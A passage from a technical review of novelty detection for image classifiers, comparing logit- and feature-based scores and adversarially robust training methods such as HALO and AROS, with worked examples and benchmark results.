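Softmax then turns the revised logits into probabilities. OpenMax flags the input if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low. The algorithm printed in the paper has $1 - F_k$ where the text describes $F_k$. An implementation that follows the printed algorithm would reduce the logits of the most typical images the most.

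Suppose a classifier gives images of cars average logits of 9 for car, 2 for bus and 1 for lorry, and gives a synthetic image logits of 9, −4 and −5. The maximum logit is 9 in both cases, but the synthetic image's logits are a distance of 8.5 from the average. If OpenMax moves 80% of the image's car logit to "unknown", the car logit falls to 1.8, "unknown" receives 7.2, and the detector flags the image.

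The paper tested OpenMax with an ImageNet classifier on 80,000 images, including 15,000 of novel classes and 15,000 synthetic images made to fool classifiers. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best threshold on softmax probability. The paper did not test adversarial perturbations. It predicted that OpenMax would miss perturbations that change the predicted class to a closely related one, but that more distant classes would be difficult to target because the attacker would also have to keep the other 999 logits in a plausible pattern.

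Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, showed that an attacker can do this by using the pattern itself as the target. Their attack, LOTS, minimises the squared distance between an image's logits and a target, as in the logit mimicry in the previous section. It also works on the features of any other layer.

The attack was tested on eight photographs, two synthetic patterns and two images of random noise. The goal was to alter each image so that a GoogLeNet classifier would assign it to each of the other classes in turn. The more conventional version of the attack used target logits of 100 for the chosen class and −100 for all others. It reached at least 99% of the classes when the network used softmax, but between 64.5% and 91.0% when it used OpenMax. With the average logits of the chosen class as the target, the attack on OpenMax reached between 94.7% and 100%, about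 the same as the attack on softmax. Most of the changes to the images were barely visible.

The two noise images matter most for novelty detection because OpenMax had correctly flagged both as unknown. After small changes, it accepted them as members of more than 95% of the classes the attacker tried. Rozsa and colleagues left out OpenMax's second rule, which flags inputs whose highest probability is low. That rule might have caught one altered stingray, which was classified as a goldfish with a probability of only 28.9%. However, LOTS stopped as soon as the chosen class had the highest probability, and an attacker could have kept raising it.

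### Distances between feature vectors

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the features $z$ instead of the logits. They compute the average features $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary within classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

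$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k) .$$

Fort explains that all classes share one matrix because a single class often has too few examples to estimate its own. In the example with two features, the variance within a class is 4 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. The squared distance to the car average is therefore

$$\frac{(z_1-5)^2}{4} + \frac{(z_2-2)^2}{0.25} .$$

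Multiplying out the general formula shows what this distance adds to softmax:

$$-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k) = \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac12 \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k - \tfrac12 z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z .$$

The first two terms on the right have the form of a logit, with a weight vector and a bias. The last term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it, even though it helps show whether an input is far from all the classes.

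Lee and colleagues justify the score by showing that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities take the form of a softmax. But a network can use softmax without having Gaussian features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), Sun, Ming and colleagues tested the features of their own networks and found that they were not Gaussian.

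They proposed a score that makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It scales every feature vector to length 1, written $\hat z$, and measures the distance to the $m$-th nearest training example:

$$S_{\text{NN}} = -\| \hat z - \hat z_{(m)} \| .$$

The table shows both distances for the small example, with $m = 2$. The billboard is a second novel object, with features twice those of an average car. A larger distance means an input looks more novel.

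| Input | Features | Maximum logit | Ordinary distance to car average | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average car | (5, 2) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Unusual car | (9, 2) | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Garden shed | (5, 5) | 5 | 3 | 36 | 0.32 |
| Billboard | (10, 4) | 10 | 5.4 | 22.25 | 0.08 |

The unusual car looks more novel than the shed by ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis distance corrects this by accounting for the fact that cars vary much more in the first feature than in the second. The nearest-neighbour distance also detects the shed but misses the billboard, because scaling feature vectors to length 1 makes the billboard identical to an average car.

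Each distance also has its own failures on real images. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on house numbers from SVHN. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known images, MSP accepted 67.5% of the house numbers, and the basic Mahalanobis score accepted 45.5%. The full version, which slightly alters each input to raise its score and combines distances from several layers, accepted 3.6%.

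Sun and colleagues compared basic scores on a CIFAR-10 network. Averaged over five collections of novel images, FPR95 was 57.7% for MSP, 38.0% for the energy score, 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour distance. The Mahalanobis distance performed unevenly, accepting 6.0% of the images in one collection of scenes but 83.5% in another. The energy score accepted 42.8% of the images in that second collection. An operator who doesn't know what novel inputs to expect might therefore want both a score computed from logits and one computed from features.

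### Combining confidence with the rest of the features

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, combine the energy score with a measure of the features' direction. They take the weight vector $w_k$ of the predicted class and split the feature vector into a part along $w_k$ and a residual at right angles to it:

$$z_\parallel = \frac{z \cdot w_k}{\|w_k\|^2}\, w_k, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel .$$

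Only $z_\parallel$ affects the logit of the predicted class. For each class, CORE averages the residuals of some training images to find their typical direction $r_k$. It then computes the cosine of the angle between a new input's residual and $r_k$, and adds this to the energy score after putting both on a common scale:

$$S_{\text{CORE}} = \frac{S_{\text{energy}} - m_E}{s_E} + \frac{\cos(z_\perp, r_k) - m_R}{s_R} .$$

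Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each score on known images. In the two-feature example, the residual can only point up or down. The shed's residual points up, as every car's does, so CORE would miss the shed. With hundreds of features, a residual can point in many more wrong directions.

Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other scores on five networks, using eight collections of novel images for each. The table gives average AUROC. MDS++ is a Mahalanobis distance computed after scaling the feature vectors to the same length.

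| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 0.802 | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.810 |
| Energy score | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
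| MDS++ | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

CORE had the highest average of all the scores and was best on the three ImageNet networks. Another method that combines two distances did better on CIFAR-100 (0.877 and 0.851) but much worse on ImageNet. CORE still accepted an average of 59.2% of novel images (its FPR95), compared with 66.3% for the energy score.

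The comparison puts the nearest-neighbour score at a disadvantage because it used only 1% of the ImageNet training images. With all of them, its AUROC on ViT, a vision transformer, rose from 0.448 to 0.778, and its average AUROC over the three ImageNet networks was 0.811. That is still below the 0.826 of MLS, which needs no stored images. CORE needs only about 13 images per class.

The word "robust" in the paper's subtitle refers to consistent results across networks and datasets. The experiments include no attack.

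The right angle between $z_\parallel$ and $z_\perp$ only partly supports Yang and colleagues' argument that the two parts of CORE fail on different inputs. The residual has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but it does affect the other logits, which the energy score also uses. CORE also improved on the energy score by 5 points on the ViT, whose final layer might discard nothing, since it has 768 features and its 1,000 class weight vectors could span the whole feature space. The gain may therefore come from comparing the input with its predicted class, not from information the classifier discards. The measured correlation between the two parts is better evidence that they complement each other. On known images it was below 0.1 for three networks, 0.32 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the WideResNet.

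### Large changes that keep the label

Most attacks make a small change to an image to alter its label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied the opposite, a large change that makes the image unrecognisable to people but leaves its label unchanged. The attack repeatedly raises the network's confidence in the original label. Whenever the altered image comes too close to the original, the attack pushes it back out to a minimum Euclidean distance.

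On CIFAR-10, a distance of 12 corresponds to a typical change of about 55 in each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The network still gave every altered image its original label, with nearly 100% confidence. The table shows recognition and detection rates, in per cent, as the distance grew. The detection thresholds flagged 5% of unaltered images that Borji had not used to fit the detectors.

| Minimum distance | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
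|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy (ResNet-18 images) | 88 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| Detection by MSP, ResNet-18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection by energy score, ResNet-18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection by Mahalanobis, ResNet-18 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Detection by Mahalanobis, vision transformer | 1 | 14 | 33 | 41 | 50 |

The figures for people come from a pilot with five participants, who labelled 85% of the unaltered images correctly. At the largest distance, they made only 12 judgements, one of them correct. Random noise of the same size made the images about as hard to recognise. The pilot therefore shows that people stop recognising the object while the network still gives it the same label, but not that the attack makes images harder to recognise than noise does. A second network, used as a stand-in for people, still recognised 48.5% of the altered images at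 that distance, compared with 14.5% of the noisy ones.

MSP's failure is unsurprising, because raising confidence in the original label also raises MSP. The table therefore compares logit scores, which this attack is well suited to fooling, with a distance score that it does not target. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't measure recognisability either. It flagged every altered ResNet-18 image at a distance of 1, although people could still recognise nearly all of them. It seems to detect unusual features left by the attack.

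The results were similar on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-152, where the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the altered images and the logit scores flagged none. On the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance never flagged more than half of them. That transformer was small and had 83.2% accuracy, so larger ones may behave differently.

A nearest-neighbour score based on angles flagged none of the altered images on the ResNet-18, even though such scores beat the Mahalanobis distance on natural images in tests by Sun and colleagues. Borji explains that the features of the altered images still pointed in nearly the same direction as those of training images. The billboard in the earlier example escapes detection for the same reason.

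Borji then let the attacker take the detector into account by minimising

$$L_{\text{class}}(x') + \lambda\, d_{\text{Maha}}(x') ,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss for the original label, $d_{\text{Maha}}$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The minimum distance from the original image stayed at about 12.

| Weight λ on the detector | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
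|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that keep their label, % | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 77 | 16 |
| Detection by Mahalanobis, % | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection by MSP, % | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 34 | 9 |

With $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.02, the attack evaded the Mahalanobis detector completely, with almost no trade-off. It also evaded a second one that Borji had fitted on separate data. Borji concludes that an attacker only has to know that the detector uses a feature distance, not the distance's parameters. But both detectors used features from the same network, which the attacker could inspect, so the result doesn't show that someone without access to the network could evade them.

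On the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance detected 43% of the images before the attacker took it into account and none afterwards, with $\lambda$ at 0.001. The attack also evaded detection on a ResNet-18 trained to resist small perturbations.

Measuring distances in more layers didn't help once the attacker targeted those layers too. When an attack targeted only the distance in the last feature layer, a detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images. When the attack targeted both layers, neither detector flagged any images, and every image kept its label. A detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class appeared to withstand the attack only because its threshold came from the data used to fit it, and it falsely flagged 77% of new unaltered images.

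### Deciding whether to add a second score

Whether a second score helps detect natural novelty depends on the network and on how closely the novel classes resemble the known ones. CORE improved on the energy score by 4.3 points of AUROC on average. But the energy score alone beat CORE on four of the five networks in tests with SSB-Hard, a set of novel ImageNet classes that resemble the known ones, and with CIFAR-10 images given to CIFAR-100 networks. With ResNet-50, for example, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.703 and CORE had 0.676. CORE did better with all three ImageNet networks on NINCO, another collection of similar classes. An operator who expects similar classes should therefore test the combination on examples of them before adopting it.

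A Mahalanobis distance computed from a convolutional network's features can catch attacks that the logit scores miss, if the attacker targets only the logits. This may depend on how much the attack changes the image. Borji's detector flagged 98% of images altered by a standard PGD attack, while the Mahalanobis detector in the ALOE paper missed most such images at a budget of 1/255. A very small change probably moves the features less, but differences between the two detectors may also explain the gap.

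CORE's sum lets a high value in one part make up for a low value in the other, although Yang and colleagues describe it as flagging an input if either part is abnormal. Suppose known images have an average energy score of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and an average cosine of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A novel image with an energy score of 10 and a cosine of 0.1 has a CORE score of −4. If an attacker raises its energy score to 18 without changing the residual, the CORE score becomes 0, the average for known images.

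Taking the lower of the two standardised scores would prevent this, much as EGUR-A counts only its weakest check. Yang and colleagues tried a smoothed version of this rule, and their average AUROC fell only from 0.849 to 0.838, a drop worth accepting if attacks on the logits are a concern.

Borji's results give little reason to expect any of these distances to protect against an attacker who knows about the second score and can inspect the network. An attacker without access to the network may find evasion harder. A second convolutional network gave the original label to 50% of the images made with the ResNet-18 at a distance of 12, and the vision transformer gave it to 25%. Borji didn't test whether images that evade the Mahalanobis detector on one network also evade it on another.

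A second detector also raises its own false alarms. If each of two detectors flags 5% of known inputs, together they can flag up to 10%. To be sure of keeping the combined rate at 5%, the operator has to make each detector less sensitive, and the logit score then misses more novel inputs than it did alone.

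## Training the classifier to resist manipulation

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's outputs steady when pixels change slightly, and it includes no novel inputs. The defences in this section address these gaps by training the classifier on unfamiliar images, altered images, or a mixture of the two.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images, called outliers, that contain none of the known classes. The network learns to label the known images as usual and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the outliers. As *HALO* gives it, the training minimises

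$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x'), U)\big] .$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The second term uses the KL divergence to measure how far the network's output is from $U$, which gives every class the same probability. The divergence is 0 when all classes are equally probable and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when one class has all the probability. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

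If the garden shed from the first section were used as an outlier in training, its top probability of 0.9988 would give a divergence of 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Training would therefore change the weights until the network assigned the shed a lower probability of being a car. It could also lead the network to develop detectors for planks and padlocks.

The second term only makes the probabilities equal. Logits of 9, 9 and 9 minimize it even though the maximum logit is 9. Outlier exposure therefore doesn't guarantee that MLS or the energy score will fall. Both scores do fall when the average logit is nearly constant, as in the networks that Dietterich and Guyer trained.

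Outlier exposure works well on unaltered images but offers almost no protection against an attacker. In the HALO experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 0.966 across six collections of novel images. An attack that altered the novel images by at most 8/255 reduced that average to 0.010.

### Adding the attacker to the training

ALOE trains on altered versions of both the known images and the outliers:

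$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big] .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For each image, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most, usually with about ten steps of PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The search is repeated for every batch because a perturbation that was the worst for the old weights may be harmless for the new ones.

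In the first term, the attacker tries to make a known image look like another class. A car image with logits of 9, 2 and 1 has a loss of only 0.001, but if a perturbation can move the logits to 6, 5 and 1, the loss rises to 0.32, which training can then reduce.

The second term covers the outliers. Suppose the network already handles the shed almost correctly, with logits of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The loss is 1.18, just above its minimum of 1.10. A perturbation that moved the logits to 3, −1 and −2 would raise the loss to 3.02. This term equals the energy score minus the average logit, which is what the softmax attack in the section on testing is designed to raise.

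Some defences, including ACET (the training method that Hein and colleagues proposed) and ATOM, alter outliers but leave known images unchanged, so they don't prepare the network for attacks that make a known input look novel.

### Why known classes alone are not enough

Researchers developed adversarial training for classifiers before anyone applied it to novelty detection. The HALO paper tests whether using it on the known classes alone is enough, with points in a plane as the data. Two squares contain the known classes, two more contain the outliers, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 in each direction. The horizontal gap between a known square and the nearest outlier square is 4. Even if points on both sides move the full 1.5 toward each other, a strip 1 unit wide remains where a boundary could separate them perfectly.

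A small network trained with ordinary outlier exposure separated known points from outliers when the points were unaltered, but not when they were altered. Adding attacks on the known points to the training made the network robust around the known squares, but points near the outlier squares could still pass as known. Adding attacks only on the outliers made it robust around the outlier squares but not the known ones. Only the network trained on both kinds of attack handled every allowed change correctly.

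The test is easier than real detection because the novel points come from the same squares as the training outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a similar experiment with outliers on only one side of the known data. Training on attacked known points widened the accepted region around them, but less on the side with outliers. Training on attacked outliers tightened that region, which made outliers slightly harder to disguise as known but made known points easier to push out of it. Because the two kinds of robustness can conflict, the weight on the outliers has to be chosen carefully.

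### Where the outliers come from

Training outliers that are far from the known classes constrain the boundary too loosely. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, illustrate this with a single feature. Suppose known inputs have values from 0 to 9, real novel inputs start at 11, and an attacker can move any value by 1. Only a boundary at 10 resists every attack.

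If the training outliers start at 11, training on attacked data forces the boundary to 10. If they start at 16, any boundary from 10 to 15 separates the training data perfectly, even under attack. A network with its boundary at 15 would therefore look robust in training but fail on the novel inputs that matter most. It would accept every novel input between 11 and 15 without any attack, and an attacker could disguise those up to 16.

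The main methods differ mostly in how they try to obtain outliers close to the known classes.

| Method | Source of outliers | What the training optimises | Altered in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | A fixed collection | Correct labels for known images, equal probabilities for outliers | Known images and outliers |
| ATOM | The most informative images in a collection | An extra class for unknown inputs | Some outliers |
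| ATD | A small collection and generated features | A discriminator that separates known from novel | Known images and real outliers |
| RODEO | Images synthesised to resemble known ones | Separation of known images from outliers | Known images and outliers |
| AROS | Unlikely feature vectors for each known class | Stable features and a two-way output | Known images, in the first stage |
| HALO | A fixed collection | Correct or equal probabilities that also stay steady | Known images and outliers |

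ATOM's outlier mining searches the collection for informative training images instead of drawing images at random. This makes better use of a large collection, but it can't supply kinds of outlier that the collection lacks.

ATD generates some of its outliers. It starts with a classifier already trained to resist attacks and uses its features $z$. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $n$ into artificial feature vectors, while a discriminator $D$ learns to give known features a value near 1 and all others a value near 0:

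$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\log \min_\delta D(z(x+\delta)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\log\big(1-\max_\delta D(z(x'+\delta))\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_n \log\big(1-D(G(n))\big) .$$

The first term rewards the discriminator for recognising known images that have been altered to look as unfamiliar as possible, and the second for rejecting real outliers altered to look as familiar as possible. The third covers generated features, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't attack during training because the generator is already adjusting them to fool the discriminator. In their two-dimensional test, attacking the generated points as well didn't help, possibly because those points kept changing. Features are also easier to generate than whole images because they contain far fewer numbers.

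RODEO uses a diffusion model, which generates images, and CLIP, a model trained on images and text. According to Mirzaei and Mathis, it is meant to produce varied outliers that still match the known images in style and content.

### HALO's joint objective

ALOE trains only on altered images, which tends to lower accuracy on unaltered ones. HALO instead keeps the unaltered images and adds a penalty for how much an attack can change the output. It takes this idea from TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers. For the known images and the outliers, the losses are

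$$\ell_{\text{known}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_\delta \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma \log p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta),$$

$$\ell_{\text{outlier}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'), U\big) + \beta \max_\delta \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'), p(x'+\delta)\big) .$$

Training minimises the sum of the two losses, with a weight $\eta$ on the outlier loss. The first term of each loss sets the right output for the unaltered image. The second makes the output hard to change by altering the image, whatever that output is. As training proceeds, known images get confident outputs and outliers get evenly spread ones, so the same search for $\delta$ becomes an attack that makes known images look unfamiliar and outliers look familiar.

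The last term of the first loss uses an ordinary, non-robust classifier as a helper. HALO doubles the perturbation and trains the network to classify $x+2\delta$ as $\tilde y$, the label the helper predicts for $x+\delta$. This discourages the network from becoming insensitive to changes well beyond the perturbation budget, which would lower accuracy without adding protection.

HALO's developers compared their method with earlier ones on the same ResNet-18 architecture, with CIFAR-10 as the known data. They attacked every detector with 40 steps of PGD and perturbations of up to 8/255, targeting each detector's own output. TRADES trains on known images alone. The table gives AUROC averaged over six sets of novel images.

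| Training | Unaltered | Known lowered | Novel raised | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

As expected from the two-dimensional test, ATOM gives some protection against disguised novel images but almost none when the attacker alters known ones. That may be acceptable to an operator who worries only about disguised novel objects and expects the attacker to make very small changes. With changes limited to 1/255, ATOM did slightly better than HALO on altered novel images.

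TRADES fits the prediction less well. It uses no outliers, yet its AUROC on altered novel images is far above that of outlier exposure and slightly above ALOE's. Real novel images share many features with known ones, so training that makes those features stable on cars probably makes them stable on sheds too. In the plane, by contrast, the outliers lay in regions that the known classes never reached.

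When the attacker altered the novel images, both TRADES and HALO lost about 0.115 of AUROC, so HALO ended higher mainly because it started higher. Drops from different starting points aren't strictly comparable, but a separate experiment also supports this explanation. Removing HALO's outliers and keeping the helper lowered AUROC from 0.920 to 0.763 on unaltered images and from 0.604 to 0.437 with both groups altered. Removing only the helper lowered AUROC by less than 0.02 in each case, although the developers also changed $\beta$ in that comparison to keep the robust accuracy similar.

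ATD's average depends heavily on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits. With both groups altered, ATD's AUROC was 0.955 on MNIST and between 0.350 and 0.460 on the other five collections. Without MNIST, its average falls to 0.396, below TRADES's 0.486. HALO had the highest AUROC on each of the other five collections, but on CIFAR-100, whose classes most resemble the known ones, it reached only 0.489, slightly worse than chance.

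The attack on HALO seems to have been strong enough for its type, since doubling the steps to 80 lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.0005. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data and MSP as the score, the white-box attack on both groups reduced the AUROC to 0.455, compared with 0.692 for perturbations copied from ATD and 0.686 for a search that used no gradients. Misleading gradients therefore probably don't explain HALO's robustness. However, HALO's developers ran all these attacks, so the figures are an independent check on ALOE, ATOM and ATD but not on HALO.

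They also say an operator can tune the method by giving more weight to robustness on known images or on outliers. The best settings for each purpose gave AUROCs only 0.4 points apart on altered known images and 0.3 points apart on altered novel ones, so avoiding badly chosen weights matters more than fine-tuning them for either purpose.

### Stable features in AROS

AROS needs no collection of outliers. Mirzaei and Mathis first train a classifier on adversarially attacked images from the known classes and extract its features. They then fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and draw artificial feature vectors from the regions where that class is least likely. The final stage learns to distinguish these vectors from the features of known images.

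In that stage, a neural ordinary differential equation moves the features along a learned flow for a fixed time:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z) .$$

An equilibrium is a point $z^*$ where $h(z^*) = 0$, so features that start there stay there. It is asymptotically stable if features that start close enough also end up there. The method's reference to Lyapunov is to this property. For most equilibria, it holds when every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of $h$ has a negative real part. Checking eigenvalues during training would be awkward, so AROS uses a simpler sufficient condition, which is that each diagonal entry of the matrix is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The training loss penalizes breaking this condition and $h$ being far from zero at the training features, and it also includes the ordinary loss for separating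 known features from artificial ones. A last layer with orthogonal weights helps keep the two groups apart.

Stability protects a decision only if an attacker can't push the features across the boundary that always lies between two stable equilibria. For example, the one-feature flow $dz/dt = z - z^3$ has stable equilibria at 1, which here represents known, and −1, which represents novel. A known input that starts at 0.8 is almost exactly at 1 after 5 units of time, the duration AROS uses. If an attacker moves the starting point to 0.5, the input still ends up near 1. But if an input starts at 0.2 and the attacker moves it to −0.1, the flow carries it to about −1 instead of 1, which makes the attacker's small change much larger. The theorems don't limit how far a change in pixels can move the features, so they don't guarantee that an altered image keeps its decision.

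Even so, the measured results are very strong. Mirzaei and Mathis altered both known and novel images using 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starts, with a budget of 8/255 for the small images and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after the attack.

| Known and novel data | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.820, 0.371 | 0.756, 0.378 | 0.882, 0.801 |
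| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.575, 0.121 | 0.615, 0.290 | 0.743, 0.670 |
| ImageNet, textures | 0.742, 0.157 | 0.713, 0.194 | 0.783, 0.692 |

RODEO did much better on other data. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and scenes from LSUN as the novel images, it had an AUROC of 0.851 under attack, against 0.824 for AROS. Mirzaei also led the work on RODEO, so its low figures don't come from a rival team. But some of the paper's comparisons need caution, because the figures for ALOE and ATD on two collections of scenes are identical whether the known data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which looks like a copying error.

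These figures are not enough to rank AROS above HALO, because the two teams used different networks and attacks. ALOE, which both teams tested, had an AUROC of 0.161 in one team's tests and 0.319 in the other's when CIFAR-10 was the known data, CIFAR-100 was the novel data and both were altered.

AROS may also score well under attack partly because its gradients make the attack less effective, which is a reason to test it further. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced its stability loss with an ordinary classification loss, AUROC under attack fell from 0.801 to 0.176. Both versions take their features from a network trained in the same way, so an attacker can move those features about equally far. The difference must come either from a better boundary or from gradients that weaken the attack. A stable flow shrinks gradients. In the example above, a small change near 1 shrinks by a factor of about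 22,000 over 5 units of time.

Some of the evidence suggests that misleading gradients don't explain the detector's robustness. AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, lowered AUROC only to 0.789, and a stronger adaptive version lowered it to 0.764. At a budget of 16/255, perturbations copied from other models left AUROC above 0.82, while white-box PGD lowered it to 0.703, as expected if the gradients are reliable. However, Mirzaei and Mathis aimed their white-box attacks at the final score. A more demanding test would alter a novel image until its features, before they enter the flow, match those of a known one. Rozsa and colleagues' LOTS attack can do this, and if the match is close enough, no later step can separate the two images.

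### Limiting the length of the logits

Another change to training needs neither outliers nor attacks. With the ordinary loss, a network can always improve its result on a correctly labelled image by making the logits larger. Doubling the car's logits lowers the loss from about 0.001 to about 0.000001, although the network has learned nothing new about cars. Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their length and a constant temperature $T$ before computing the loss:

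$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(T\|f\|)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k/(T\|f\|)}} .$$

The original and the doubled logits now give the same loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. This should help with natural novelty, where a long logit vector can hide a poor match with every class.

LogitNorm's training includes no altered images, so good results on natural novel images don't show that it resists attacks. It also normalises the logits only inside the training loss. An attacker can still lengthen the logit vector if the deployed detector uses raw logits, or change the vector's direction if it uses normalised ones. Suppose a novel image has logits of 5, 4.8 and 1. With $T = 0.1$, its highest normalised probability is 0.57. An attacker who lowers the second logit to 2.8 raises that probability to 0.98, even though the logit vector gets shorter, from 7.0 to 5.8.

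### How training changes which score works

An operator who retrains a network must also choose the detection score again. Mirzaei and Mathis compared three scores on networks trained in different ways, using SVHN house numbers as the novel images. SODEF is a classifier that contains a stable flow like the one in AROS. The table gives AUROC on unaltered images.

| Known data and training | MSP | OpenMax | Mahalanobis |
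|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.851 | 0.865 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10, SODEF | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.714 | 0.939 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 0.746 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| CIFAR-100, SODEF | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.718 |

With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 27 points. Adversarial training reduces that lead to 7 points, and with SODEF the Mahalanobis distance is the worst of the three detectors. Replacing an ordinary network with a robust one would therefore remove most of the benefit of using the Mahalanobis distance, even without an attack.

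The HALO paper reports a similar result. On its trained network, the energy score had an average AUROC of 0.911 on unaltered images and MSP had 0.899, but a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance had 0.832. The paper notes that this distance method beats MSP on ordinary networks. Its result under attack, 0.596 with both groups altered, probably also overstates its robustness, because the attack targeted the softmax output instead of the distance. Of the scores tested, the energy score and a generalised form of entropy were the best choices for a network trained with HALO.

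### What the protection costs

Robust training lowers accuracy on the known classes. HALO's network labelled 84.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary training usually brings such a network well above 90%. Its accuracy fell to 47.6% when an attacker altered the images to change their predicted labels. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60.5% without an attack and 22.8% with one. ATD and AROS also build on adversarially trained classifiers, so an operator who takes labels from those classifiers loses a similar amount of accuracy.

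Training a classifier to resist manipulation can also make it worse at detecting novelty in unaltered images. HALO's average AUROC on unaltered images was 0.911, compared with 0.966 for plain outlier exposure. AROS accepted 39.3% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, and 45.2% when both groups were altered. For a system that nobody attacks, the weaker detection may outweigh the protection.

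Robust training can also help when nobody is attacking the detector. Mirzaei and Mathis added 15 ordinary kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to both known and novel images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, AROS had an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.749 for the best of the eight other detectors. Robust training might therefore be worthwhile for a detector whose camera often takes poor pictures.

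The methods also perform poorly on harder data. When CIFAR-100 was the known data, none of the methods in the HALO paper reached an AUROC of 0.5 with both groups altered. HALO averaged 0.303 over five novel collections, slightly below TRADES at 0.324. The number of classes explains only part of this. With only 25 of the 100 classes, HALO's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images still fell from 0.741 to 0.307 under attack.

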